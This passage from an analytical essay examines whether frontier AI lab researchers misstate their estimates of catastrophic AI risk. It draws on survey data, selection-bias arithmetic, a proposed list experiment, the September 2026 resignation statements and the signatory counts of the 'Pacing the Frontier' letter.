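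Readers seemed to like an OpenAI researcher's comment most. The researcher wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone seemed really bad, and wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Nanda was puzzled by the comment's popularity, because someone who strongly opposed any government ban could have agreed with every word. The researcher was apparently much more pessimistic than the literal wording suggested. So even on LessWrong, a lab employee can win approval with a statement that commits them to very little.

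Some readers thought the proposed scepticism towards silent employees amounted to a threat. One of the writers compared it to how people treat someone who takes all the pizza at a conference. That person gets dirty looks and a bad reputation, but nobody threatens them. The comparison describes social pressure fairly exactly, and a researcher who cares about friends in these circles could reasonably find that pressure uncomfortable.

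The demand concerns a preference, so a researcher who doesn't want a ban could escape suspicion by pretending to want one, without changing her p(doom). That would be preference falsification in Kuran's original sense. Another commenter said nobody should feel pushed into statements more extreme than their real views, but thought such pressure was still a long way off. Someone replied that this was only because the norm didn't exist yet.

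Other critics object to safety researchers working at labs at all. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticizes careers advice for making the labs look more careful about safety than they have been. To someone who believes that, a lab employee's public statement would be enough only if it came with a resignation.

### Selection and conformity

Members of safety circles could give high estimates of catastrophic risk because they adjust to one another, or because worried people join. The second effect, selection, can raise a circle's estimates a great deal even if no one conforms. Suppose 1,000 researchers have the same mix of beliefs as in the earlier newspaper example, and each researcher's chance of joining a safety circle equals her own estimate of the risk.

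| Private estimate | Researchers | Number who join |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |

The average estimate is 7.7% among all the researchers and about 35% among the 77 who join, although nobody has exaggerated or changed her mind. The example is invented, so its closeness to the summit's mean of 34% is a coincidence. But the example does show that the survey's high average is not evidence of exaggeration.

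Which labs these circles can influence also depends on who joins and who stays. An OpenAI employee wrote on LessWrong that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often become stressed and leave. If so, the average OpenAI employee has fewer worried friends at work than the average Anthropic employee, and less reason to care what safety circles think.

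To detect conformity, someone would have to ask people for their estimates before they joined and again a year or two later, ideally both with and without their names attached. The summit survey collected estimates only once. Even a rise in estimates would be hard to interpret, because new members also read the arguments, and some will find them convincing.

### Do these circles make people overstate the risk?

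The best evidence of conformity concerns deference. In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote in a post called "Death with Dignity" that humanity is almost certain to die soon. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel wrote that the post contained no substantial arguments and that he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much impact if somebody else had written it. But a reader who raises her estimate of the risk from 10% to 30% because she trusts Yudkowsky, and then says 30% in public, isn't overstating what she believes.

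A few people have reported feeling pressure to accept arguments that hadn't persuaded them. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, breaks the catastrophe into steps that must all happen and multiplies their probabilities. This method tends to produce low totals, since six steps at 80% each come to only 26%. Soares has argued that it is biased. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum felt social pressure to agree and drop the method, but would have preferred to give both approaches some weight. In another discussion, someone with unorthodox views about AI risk reported no strong pressure of that kind. Someone replied that this person's estimates were fairly close to the community's median, which may explain the lack of pressure.

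Members may also overestimate how alarmed their peers are. One LessWrong commenter guessed that about 35% of people working full-time on AI safety because of existential risk would put the chance of doom above 80%. At the summit, only 15% of respondents put it at 70% or more. The groups and questions differed, so the guess may have been right for the people it described. If it was too high, a newcomer who shared it could feel pressure to match a consensus that didn't exist.

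Alarm can also spread quickly through a small network. By November 2026, warnings from the most influential people in AI safety had become much more urgent. Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes this as an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom still thought such risks were more likely to be a few years away. Those raising the alarm also had new evidence, because METR had just estimated that AI was developing about twice as fast at Anthropic as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. But Anthropic withheld the most important data, and OpenAI reported a much smaller effect on a similar measure. Cotra, who was among the alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed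 better evidence.

These circles also have habits that discourage exaggeration. Their members value calibration, meaning that things they call 10% likely should happen about 10% of the time. Even Yudkowsky complained in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that most people lack the training to give a meaningful probability of doom. Soares has noticed people with very high estimates giving hesitant answers because they don't want to look overconfident to others who put the risk at about 25%. In those conversations, pressure from within safety circles was lowering the estimates people stated.

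People in these circles also worry about false alarms. In the LessWrong debate, someone who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause said that it now looked premature, and that asking again too early could use up political support that would be needed later. Open disagreement is also common. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with safety experts, reports more opposition to the standard views than its author expected and concludes that the field is more divided than an outsider might think. People who disagree this openly can't be under very strong pressure to agree, although they might all still avoid putting the probability of catastrophe as low as 1%.

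*Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* alleges that advocates raise their p(doom) to near certainty to justify wanting regulation. The allegation concerns advocates in general, not lab staff. There seems to be no documented case of a lab researcher admitting to inflating an estimate to please safety circles.

Hardly anyone has looked for lab researchers who exaggerated their risk estimates to impress friends in these circles, and admitting it would be awkward. Lab employees who confess on LessWrong to having held back concerns get thanks and encouragement, because readers already think the labs say too little. An employee who confessed to raising a 10% estimate to 20% would have broken the community's rules about honest estimates, and would probably lose those friends' respect.

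## What confidential surveys show

In a confidential survey, a researcher who has shaded her public estimate to please friends or colleagues can give the figure she believes without them finding out. Confidential answers are therefore the closest thing to a record of what researchers think when their reputation isn't at stake. If lab researchers' public estimates were consistently lower than their confidential ones, that would be good evidence that they understate the risk in public.

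### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the latest results, which Scott Alexander cited in his reply to the marketing charge. The survey ran in December 2024, but the results did not come out until September 2026, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

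Other teams have asked about the risks in different ways. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site. Severin Field surveyed 111 experts on how far they agreed with statements about AI safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, usually seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

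| Survey | People who answered | Share of those invited | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | About 10% | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% (1,489 answers) |
| UCL, June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 4.3% | The one thing about AI that worries you most | 3.4% named existential risk (3,718 answers) |
| Field, 2025 | 111 | About 10% | Agreement with nine statements | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks; 43% said such risks are overstated |
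| MIT and Queensland, late 2025 | 272 | Not in the study's abstract | Probability of a catastrophe from each of 24 risks by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 under business as usual |

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but this includes everyone who started the survey. They invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3%.

The surveys also differ in how well they protect respondents. Field's consent form promised to collect no personal information, which is about the strongest promise a survey can make. AI Impacts releases anonymised data, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. But it writes to each researcher individually and pays respondents, and Grace mentions in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she usually recognises a very small fraction of the names. Respondents therefore have to trust her team, which has received money from effective-altruist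 funders. A researcher with friends in safety circles might find that connection reassuring, or might care a little what the team thought of her answer. The UCL paper mentions a consent form and ethical approval, but doesn't describe any promise of confidentiality.

The Delphi study is the least suitable baseline because experts who learn what the rest of the group thinks may move towards that view, even if their answers are anonymous.

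### Why "over half" and "3%" can both be true

In the latest AI Impacts survey, more than half of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher. In the UCL survey, about 3% named existential risk as their chief worry. The two teams asked different questions, so these findings don't contradict each other, though journalists could easily report them as opposites.

AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". UCL asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% and is almost certain that criminals will use AI for fraud on a huge scale. She would tell AI Impacts 10% and might well tell UCL that fraud worries her most. If every researcher gave those answers, all of them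 would put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, and none would name it as their main worry.

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. It used about fifty categories, and the largest, malicious use, contained only 10.6% of responses. Several categories overlap with what safety circles mean by existential risk: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to the 3.4% gives a minority of at most 12%, which is still well above the headline figure. The true total may be lower because a response could go into up to three categories and be counted more than once.

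Both teams think they are correcting a false impression. Grace says people often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and her survey shows this is wrong. O'Donovan and colleagues think a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and make extreme threats look more central to the field than they are. Both can be right, but a lab researcher who saw only one of the two headlines would overestimate or underestimate her colleagues' concern, depending on which one she saw.

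If researchers ranked their worries by multiplying probability by the number of deaths, a 10% chance of extinction would rank above almost any amount of fraud. Either most researchers don't rank their worries this way, or they don't believe their 10% estimate the way they would believe a 10% chance of rain.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. In a 2023 experiment discussed by AI Impacts, Karger and colleagues showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers to the usual question format. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

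Grace doubts that this undermines her results. Someone who believed 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave far more than 5%, and people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than people who hadn't. She also knows of only one experiment that has found the effect. These are good reasons to think that respondents meant the numbers they typed, but weaker reasons to think that they had those numbers in mind before they took the survey. A researcher who types 10% on a form and tells a reporter "it's very unlikely" may never have had a settled belief to hide.

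*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which small changes of wording made only a modest difference to the median estimate of extinction risk. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. One set no time limit, another asked about the next 100 years, and the third asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Respondents also estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 10% for one of these four questions and 5% for the other three.

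A modest shift in opinion could have produced the median's rise from 5% to 10% in the latest survey, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The mean rose much less, to 18%, from 16.2% for the 2023 version of the question with no time limit.

All of these figures include outcomes other than extinction. Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the total respondents assign to everyone dying, and some described other disasters in their comments. The MIT and Queensland study set a much lower bar, since a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single severe hurricane can cost. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities and the same chance of one from AI-enabled weapons, even if people take steps to reduce the risks. Without those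 steps, both figures were above 20%. The experts could give these estimates without expecting anybody to die, so they aren't directly comparable to AI Impacts' 10%, though the numbers look similar.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently think that her field should take a risk seriously and that newspapers exaggerate it. But a journalist could make her sound either worried or dismissive by accurately quoting only one of these opinions.

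The two largest surveys took place in 2024, well before the Hugging Face break-in and the public warnings of September 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent but much smaller survey of 103 AI researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, while 29% expected it to be bad. Because these plausibility ratings aren't numerical probabilities, they can't show whether the median has risen above 10%.

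### Who refuses to answer

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey did not reply. If people who weren't worried were more likely to ignore it, the median answer would overstate how worried the field is.

At least one prominent sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them, objecting to the "doomer" slant of many. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he liked some of the questions, but others asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

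A sceptic who answers 0% lowers the survey's average slightly, but the results don't include sceptics who, like Dietterich, refuse to take part because they object to the questions. Dietterich explained his refusal under his own name in a popular magazine, so he evidently didn't think dismissing the survey would embarrass him.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it, because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation without specifying how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, didn't answer because she doesn't reply to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that people who get less email, often junior researchers, were more likely to answer. Her absence would bias the result only if busy people hold different views about extinction.

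Refusals can shift a median. Suppose 1,000 researchers have the same mix of views as in the earlier newspaper example, with 700 putting the risk at 1%, 200 at 10% and 100 at 50%.

| Researchers at 1% who answer | Other researchers who answer | Total answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 65 | 1% | 11.3% |
| 5% | 15% | 80 | 10% | 13.6% |

In the last row, the median is ten times too high even though every respondent answered honestly. It jumps abruptly because the example allows only three answers, and in a real survey it would move more gradually. The overall response rate in that row is 8%, which is normal for this kind of survey, so readers could not detect the problem from it.

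The same arithmetic shows how strong selection bias would have to be to produce the real result. Suppose exactly half of respondents gave at least 10%. If only a quarter of all researchers held that view, those who did would have to be three times as likely to respond as everyone else, or nine times as likely if only a tenth held it.

Selection effects this large do occur when people choose to attend an event about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of AI Impacts' question to an audience at Harvard University before a talk. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to a slightly different question, a different population and two years of progress in AI. The leaders in safety circles whose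 median was 25% had also attended an event about existential risk. If AI Impacts' respondents didn't know what the survey was about, an interest in existential risk can't have been their reason for taking part.

### AI Impacts' checks for bias

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published in any of six venues, and described the topic as "the future of AI progress". It paid respondents $50 and sent reminders, and 15% took part. The invitation linked to the project's earlier surveys, but Grace says the linked pages didn't feature extinction prominently.

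The questions about extinction probably didn't cause many people to abandon the survey. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but Grace thinks many of them had probably left before the third page, the first to mention extinction.

The project also compared people who answered with people who didn't. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and were more worried than average, so their lower response rate would have made the field look slightly less worried than it is. These differences are much smaller than the threefold difference in the example. But the comparison was between demographic groups,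 so it could miss a difference in response rates between sceptics and worried researchers of the same sex, degree and employer.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose the highest option, which described it as a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability given to extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Someone who can hardly remember discussing the subject is unlikely to have taken the survey to promote it. This is the most useful check on whether enthusiasts from safety circles produced the result, and it comes close to ruling that out.

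Sceptics like Dietterich may still have stayed away from the survey. To study this, AI Impacts gave tens of thousands of people a link in 2024 to explain why they weren't taking part, but only twelve used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI.

Grace treats this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks the true share is probably lower. If it was 10% in 2023, those people made up about 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. Grace says this is still 5% for at least one of the extinction questions, so on these assumptions refusals by sceptics barely affect the result.

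But the sample was only twelve people, and two out of twelve is statistically compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 2% to nearly half. If nearly half of the non-respondents were principled sceptics, the true median would fall to about the 15th percentile of the published answers. No other evidence suggests that there are so many silent sceptics. Researchers could find out by paying a small random sample enough that nearly all of them answered. Grace has suggested a similar test, in which the project would pay some respondents much more than $50 and compare their answers with everyone else's.

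The UCL survey had a lower response rate, and O'Donovan and colleagues paid no respondents and reported fewer checks. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. They invited people who apply AI in other sciences as well as people who develop it, which may also have lowered the share who named existential risk.

### No survey has isolated the labs

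None of the four surveys seems to report the views of frontier-lab staff separately. The closest they come is to compare industry with academia.

Karanam, who read and categorised most of the UCL responses, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% of both groups named existential risk. But only 23% of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, and some of those worked in government. If 3.4% of that 23% named existential risk, that is about thirty people. Researchers in companies were also more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

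Field found something similar. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement. Industry researchers averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. About 18 of the 111 respondents worked in industry and about 10 in safety, so one or two unusual people could have moved these averages noticeably.

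These surveys give no sign that industry researchers express more worry than academics when their answers are confidential. One might expect them to if they were hiding a great deal of worry from their employers. But "industry" includes people who build recommendation systems for shops and fraud detectors for banks. If Samuel Marks is right that senior staff at Anthropic are the more worried ones, an average for all of industry is a poor guide to what people at Anthropic think.

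A lab researcher whose public estimate is higher than the confidential median isn't necessarily overstating the risk. Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger have both publicly put the risk at about 10% or more, which is at or above the median for researchers in general. But people who volunteer a number in public are probably more worried than those who don't, and Nanda and Hubinger both work on safety, so they may sincerely disagree with the typical conference author.

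Nobody appears to have published the most relevant comparison, between what the same frontier-lab staff say with and without their names attached. The size and direction of the gap between their public and private estimates are therefore unknown.

A survey team could measure how reputation affects what researchers say publicly fairly simply if a lab's staff cooperated. The team would ask everyone the same question, with the same outcome and date, and randomly choose whose answers to publish by name and whose to keep confidential. It would have to tell people which group they were in before they answered. Some people in the named group would refuse, which would make the averages harder to compare, but a high refusal rate would be evidence that the subject is sensitive. Anonymous signatures on an open letter can't replace this survey because they record only the people who agree with the letter.

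The team could also ask everyone to guess the median answer among their colleagues. If most guessed too low, that would be evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

### How a list experiment would work

Lab staff may not answer honestly even in a confidential survey. If the survey records their employer, team and years of experience, a manager who saw the data could probably identify them, and they may not trust the survey team to keep the data from managers. A list experiment avoids this problem because respondents never tell anyone whether they hold the sensitive view.

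The survey team divides people at random into two groups. It shows one group four neutral statements, such as "I have lived in more than two countries", and asks each person only how many are true for them. The other group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100". These respondents also give only a total, so an answer of "three" doesn't reveal which three statements are true for them.

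Because the team assigned people at random, both groups should accept about the same number of neutral statements on average, so any difference between the averages must come from the extra statement. If people who see four statements accept 2.1 on average and people who see five accept 2.5, about 40% of respondents hold the sensitive view.

Anyone who accepts all five statements loses her privacy, because her total reveals that she accepts the sensitive one. The survey should therefore use a set of neutral statements that very few people would accept in full.

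The method's main weakness is that it is very imprecise. The neutral statements add random variation to the totals that has nothing to do with AI. If each group contains n people and the totals have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/n + 1/n)

With 500 people in each group, the list experiment's margin of error is 0.124, or about 12 percentage points. If the estimate is 40%, the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 52%. Asking 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points, so the list experiment needs roughly sixteen times as many people for the same precision.

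| People in each group | Total people | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 39 points |
| 100 | 200 | 28 points |
| 500 | 1,000 | 12 points |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 5 points |

A lab with 1,000 researchers would need all of them to take part to reach the 12-point margin. If only 10% responded, as in AI Impacts' latest survey, the margin would be 39 points and the result would be almost worthless. The team can reduce the margin by choosing neutral statements that tend to offset each other, so that people who accept one usually reject another. The totals then vary less, and halving their standard deviation would halve the margin.

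To learn whether people misreport their views, the team would also have to ask a third group the sensitive question directly. If the list experiment estimated that 40% hold the view, but only 25% of the third group admitted to it under their own names, that would suggest that some people understate the risk. At a lab where worry is respectable, the direct figure might be higher than the list estimate, which would suggest that some people overstate it. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap between the two figures would be about 13 points, so the team could barely detect a 15-point gap and would probably miss a 10-point one.

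Pooling results from several labs would give a larger sample but could hide the effect. If staff at one lab understate the risk because their senior colleagues ridicule it, and staff at another overstate it because their senior colleagues are alarmed, the average gap could be close to zero even though people at both labs misreport what they think.

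## Private talk, signed letters and the public statements of September 2026

Nobody has published estimates of catastrophic risk that the same lab staff gave both under their own names and confidentially, so evidence about the difference comes from messier sources. Some insiders describe what their colleagues say in private. More than a thousand lab employees have signed an open letter, nearly a quarter of them anonymously. A few researchers have spoken publicly both before and after leaving a lab.

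### What Coxon and reporters heard in private

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years researching model training there and at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to "sound sensible", and added, "I hear the same people express fear privately".

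Coxon described his own conversations, so he is a better witness than Dan Hendrycks, who said much the same in 2023 while promoting a campaign. But Coxon named nobody and gave no numbers. An executive who tells a reporter "the risks are serious" and tells Coxon "I'm frightened" could have a 10% risk in mind both times. Coxon was worried himself, and people sometimes show a worried colleague more fear than they feel.

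The next day, Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction. If so, they have already admitted the possibility in public, and his complaint must be mainly that they usually put it too mildly. He is careful about wording too, and in the same interview called the word "doom" "kind of silly".

In July, Axios reporters had described a similar contrast. They ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and nearly all say an engineered pathogen. The reporters said they wanted to state bluntly what these people say privately "and, in more careful ways, publicly". This supports Coxon's point about tone, but the leaders were describing a fear of people misusing AI to make a weapon, while Coxon was warning mainly about superintelligence. Leaders had also expressed their fear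 of pathogens publicly. A month earlier, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and two others had signed an open letter about it.

By September, Axios had spent months talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, also describes talk inside AI companies as turning increasingly to doomsday. But a source who wants coverage may tell a reporter something more dramatic than she would tell her team.

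Private worry was common before the summer's security incidents. Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* describes the 2025 meeting of the Berkeley conference, where about 350 lab leaders, scientists, activists and officials talked partly off the record. Many seemed "thrilled, awed, and also deeply worried". Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews gave a similar impression.

People also say more in private for reasons unrelated to fear. *How useful is the information you get*, a post about working inside AI companies, describes frequent conversations with staff who want its writer to be well informed but don't want to betray their employer's trust. According to the post, staff know much more than outsiders about how companies train their current models to behave safely and what goes wrong. A friend who hears these details may come away more worried than a newspaper reader, even if the researcher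 gives both the same probability of catastrophe.

### Colleagues who agreed under their own names

Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within minutes, according to *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

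Hubinger's figure is unusually clear for a lab employee's, because it specifies both the outcome and the period. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* includes his clarification that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. A reader who saw only his first post might think he was worried about current chatbots.

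Samuel Marks, also still at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years. He was speaking for himself and not for the company, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers' methods can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. A third safety researcher at Anthropic, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

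Marks remarked that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior people may know more about unreleased models. They may also have safer jobs and so be readier to admit to a worry that their juniors share. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from Marks's remark, because he could observe only what his colleagues were willing to say in front of him.

News reports differ on what jobs these people hold. Several call Hubinger the head of Anthropic's alignment science, but his LinkedIn profile and the signatory list of a July open letter describe a narrower job, leading the team that stress-tests the company's alignment work. Axios calls Marks the leader of "scalable oversight", while Nolan says he leads a team called Cognitive Oversight. The broader titles make the statements sound closer to official Anthropic policy than they were.

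The September statements followed earlier public work and statements on AI risk. Hubinger had published research on AI systems that might deceive the people training them as early as 2019, and he said in September that Anthropic had already reported faster progress towards self-improving AI than it expected. He and Marks had signed the July letter by name. Joe Carlsmith, another Anthropic employee, wrote the draft report on existential risk before joining the company, and in March 2026 he published an essay about restraining AI development for the sake of safety.

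Senior people at OpenAI had also spoken just before Coxon did. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing to build self-improving AI was risky and that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Hubinger therefore knew that a leading figure at Anthropic's main rival had publicly said something similar two days earlier.

He replied within minutes, too soon to have learned much more about AI, so Coxon's post must have prompted him. This fits the theory that people speak once enough others have spoken, but the post explains only when he spoke. He could have formed his estimate years earlier or revised it that summer, and he might have given the same answer to anyone who asked him the day before.

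### Reach, support and sanctions

Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views when he spoke to Axios on Wednesday. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), gives a figure of 169 million by 13 September, and Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* gives over 170 million soon afterwards. These figures are consistent with a single view count rising over time. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can view a post several times.

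Earlier resignations attracted far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 about 1 million, according to Lichtenberg, though both were more senior than Coxon. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's mathematical results had made the public more receptive to such warnings by September. If Lambert is right, the view count reflects how ready the public was to listen and is weak evidence of how many researchers had been hiding their fears.

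Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But Understanding AI pointed out that the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year.

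Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI. On 12 September he called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Amodei's sentence supported Coxon but didn't specify what they agree on, so it is a fair example of the careful wording Coxon had complained about.

By December 2026 there seemed to be no public report that Anthropic had disciplined Hubinger, Marks or Benton, or that any of them had taken back what he wrote. Punishing them would have looked absurd after the chief executive had largely agreed with Coxon. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies also fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire good people. A well-known alignment researcher benefits from that fear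 more than a replaceable employee does. Outsiders rarely find out if a manager gives an outspoken researcher a worse project.

### Named and anonymous signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier labs signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. By 9 September more than 1,300 people had signed.

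akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the signatory list as of 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier*, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 1,134 signatories, 867 gave their names and 267, or 23.5%, did not. The list gives an employer even for anonymous signatories, so their share of each company's signatories can be calculated. We counted the anonymous signatories for each employer in the next table ourselves.

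| Employer | All signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24.0% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 17.6% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35.1% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 17.7% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 16.7% |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 23.5% |

Google's signatories were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to sign anonymously. If everyone on the list had been equally likely to do so, a gap this large between Google and the other companies would almost never arise by chance. The gap almost certainly reflects something about Google or about the people there who chose to sign.

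Anthropic's signatories hid their names more often than OpenAI's or Meta's, even though Anthropic is the lab where worry about extinction seems most respectable. The table is therefore weak evidence that Google's researchers are the most afraid of ridicule.

The letter is also a poor guide to beliefs about catastrophe, because people could sign it without thinking one likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed attempt to control the pace might do more harm than good, but he wanted careful planning in case somebody tried. An anonymous signatory may therefore be hiding support for a policy without holding an alarming estimate of the risk.

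Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. An employee at one of these companies who stayed silent out of fear for her job would therefore have been hiding her agreement with some of its leaders.

She could have had other reasons to leave her name off. She might dislike publicity, only half agree with the letter, expect abuse from strangers online, worry that a future employer would search for her name, or not want readers to think she spoke for the company. Some people who signed by name evidently shared that last concern. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that she was signing in a personal capacity, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta added that his opinions were his own.

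The share of signers who stay anonymous wouldn't measure fear even with a perfect record of people's reasons, because the most frightened people may not sign at all. Suppose two labs each have 100 researchers who agree with the letter. At the first, 80 sign by name and 20 sign anonymously. At the second, 8 sign by name, 2 sign anonymously and 90 don't dare to sign. The anonymous share is 20% at both. Telling the labs apart would require knowing how many people at each agreed with the letter, and only a confidential survey could provide that.

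The list also can't be used to test Marks's claim about seniority, since it gives job titles only for people who gave their names.

The named signatures are more informative. Seventy people added public comments, some as blunt as Coxon would be six weeks later. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". David Clyde, who worked on pretraining there, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Swante Scholz worried that Google, his employer, was contributing to a race that made catastrophic or existential risks much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

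These four were current employees, so people at several labs could use very strong language in public without resigning first. They were also unusual, since only about 6% of signatories left a comment and most comments were milder.

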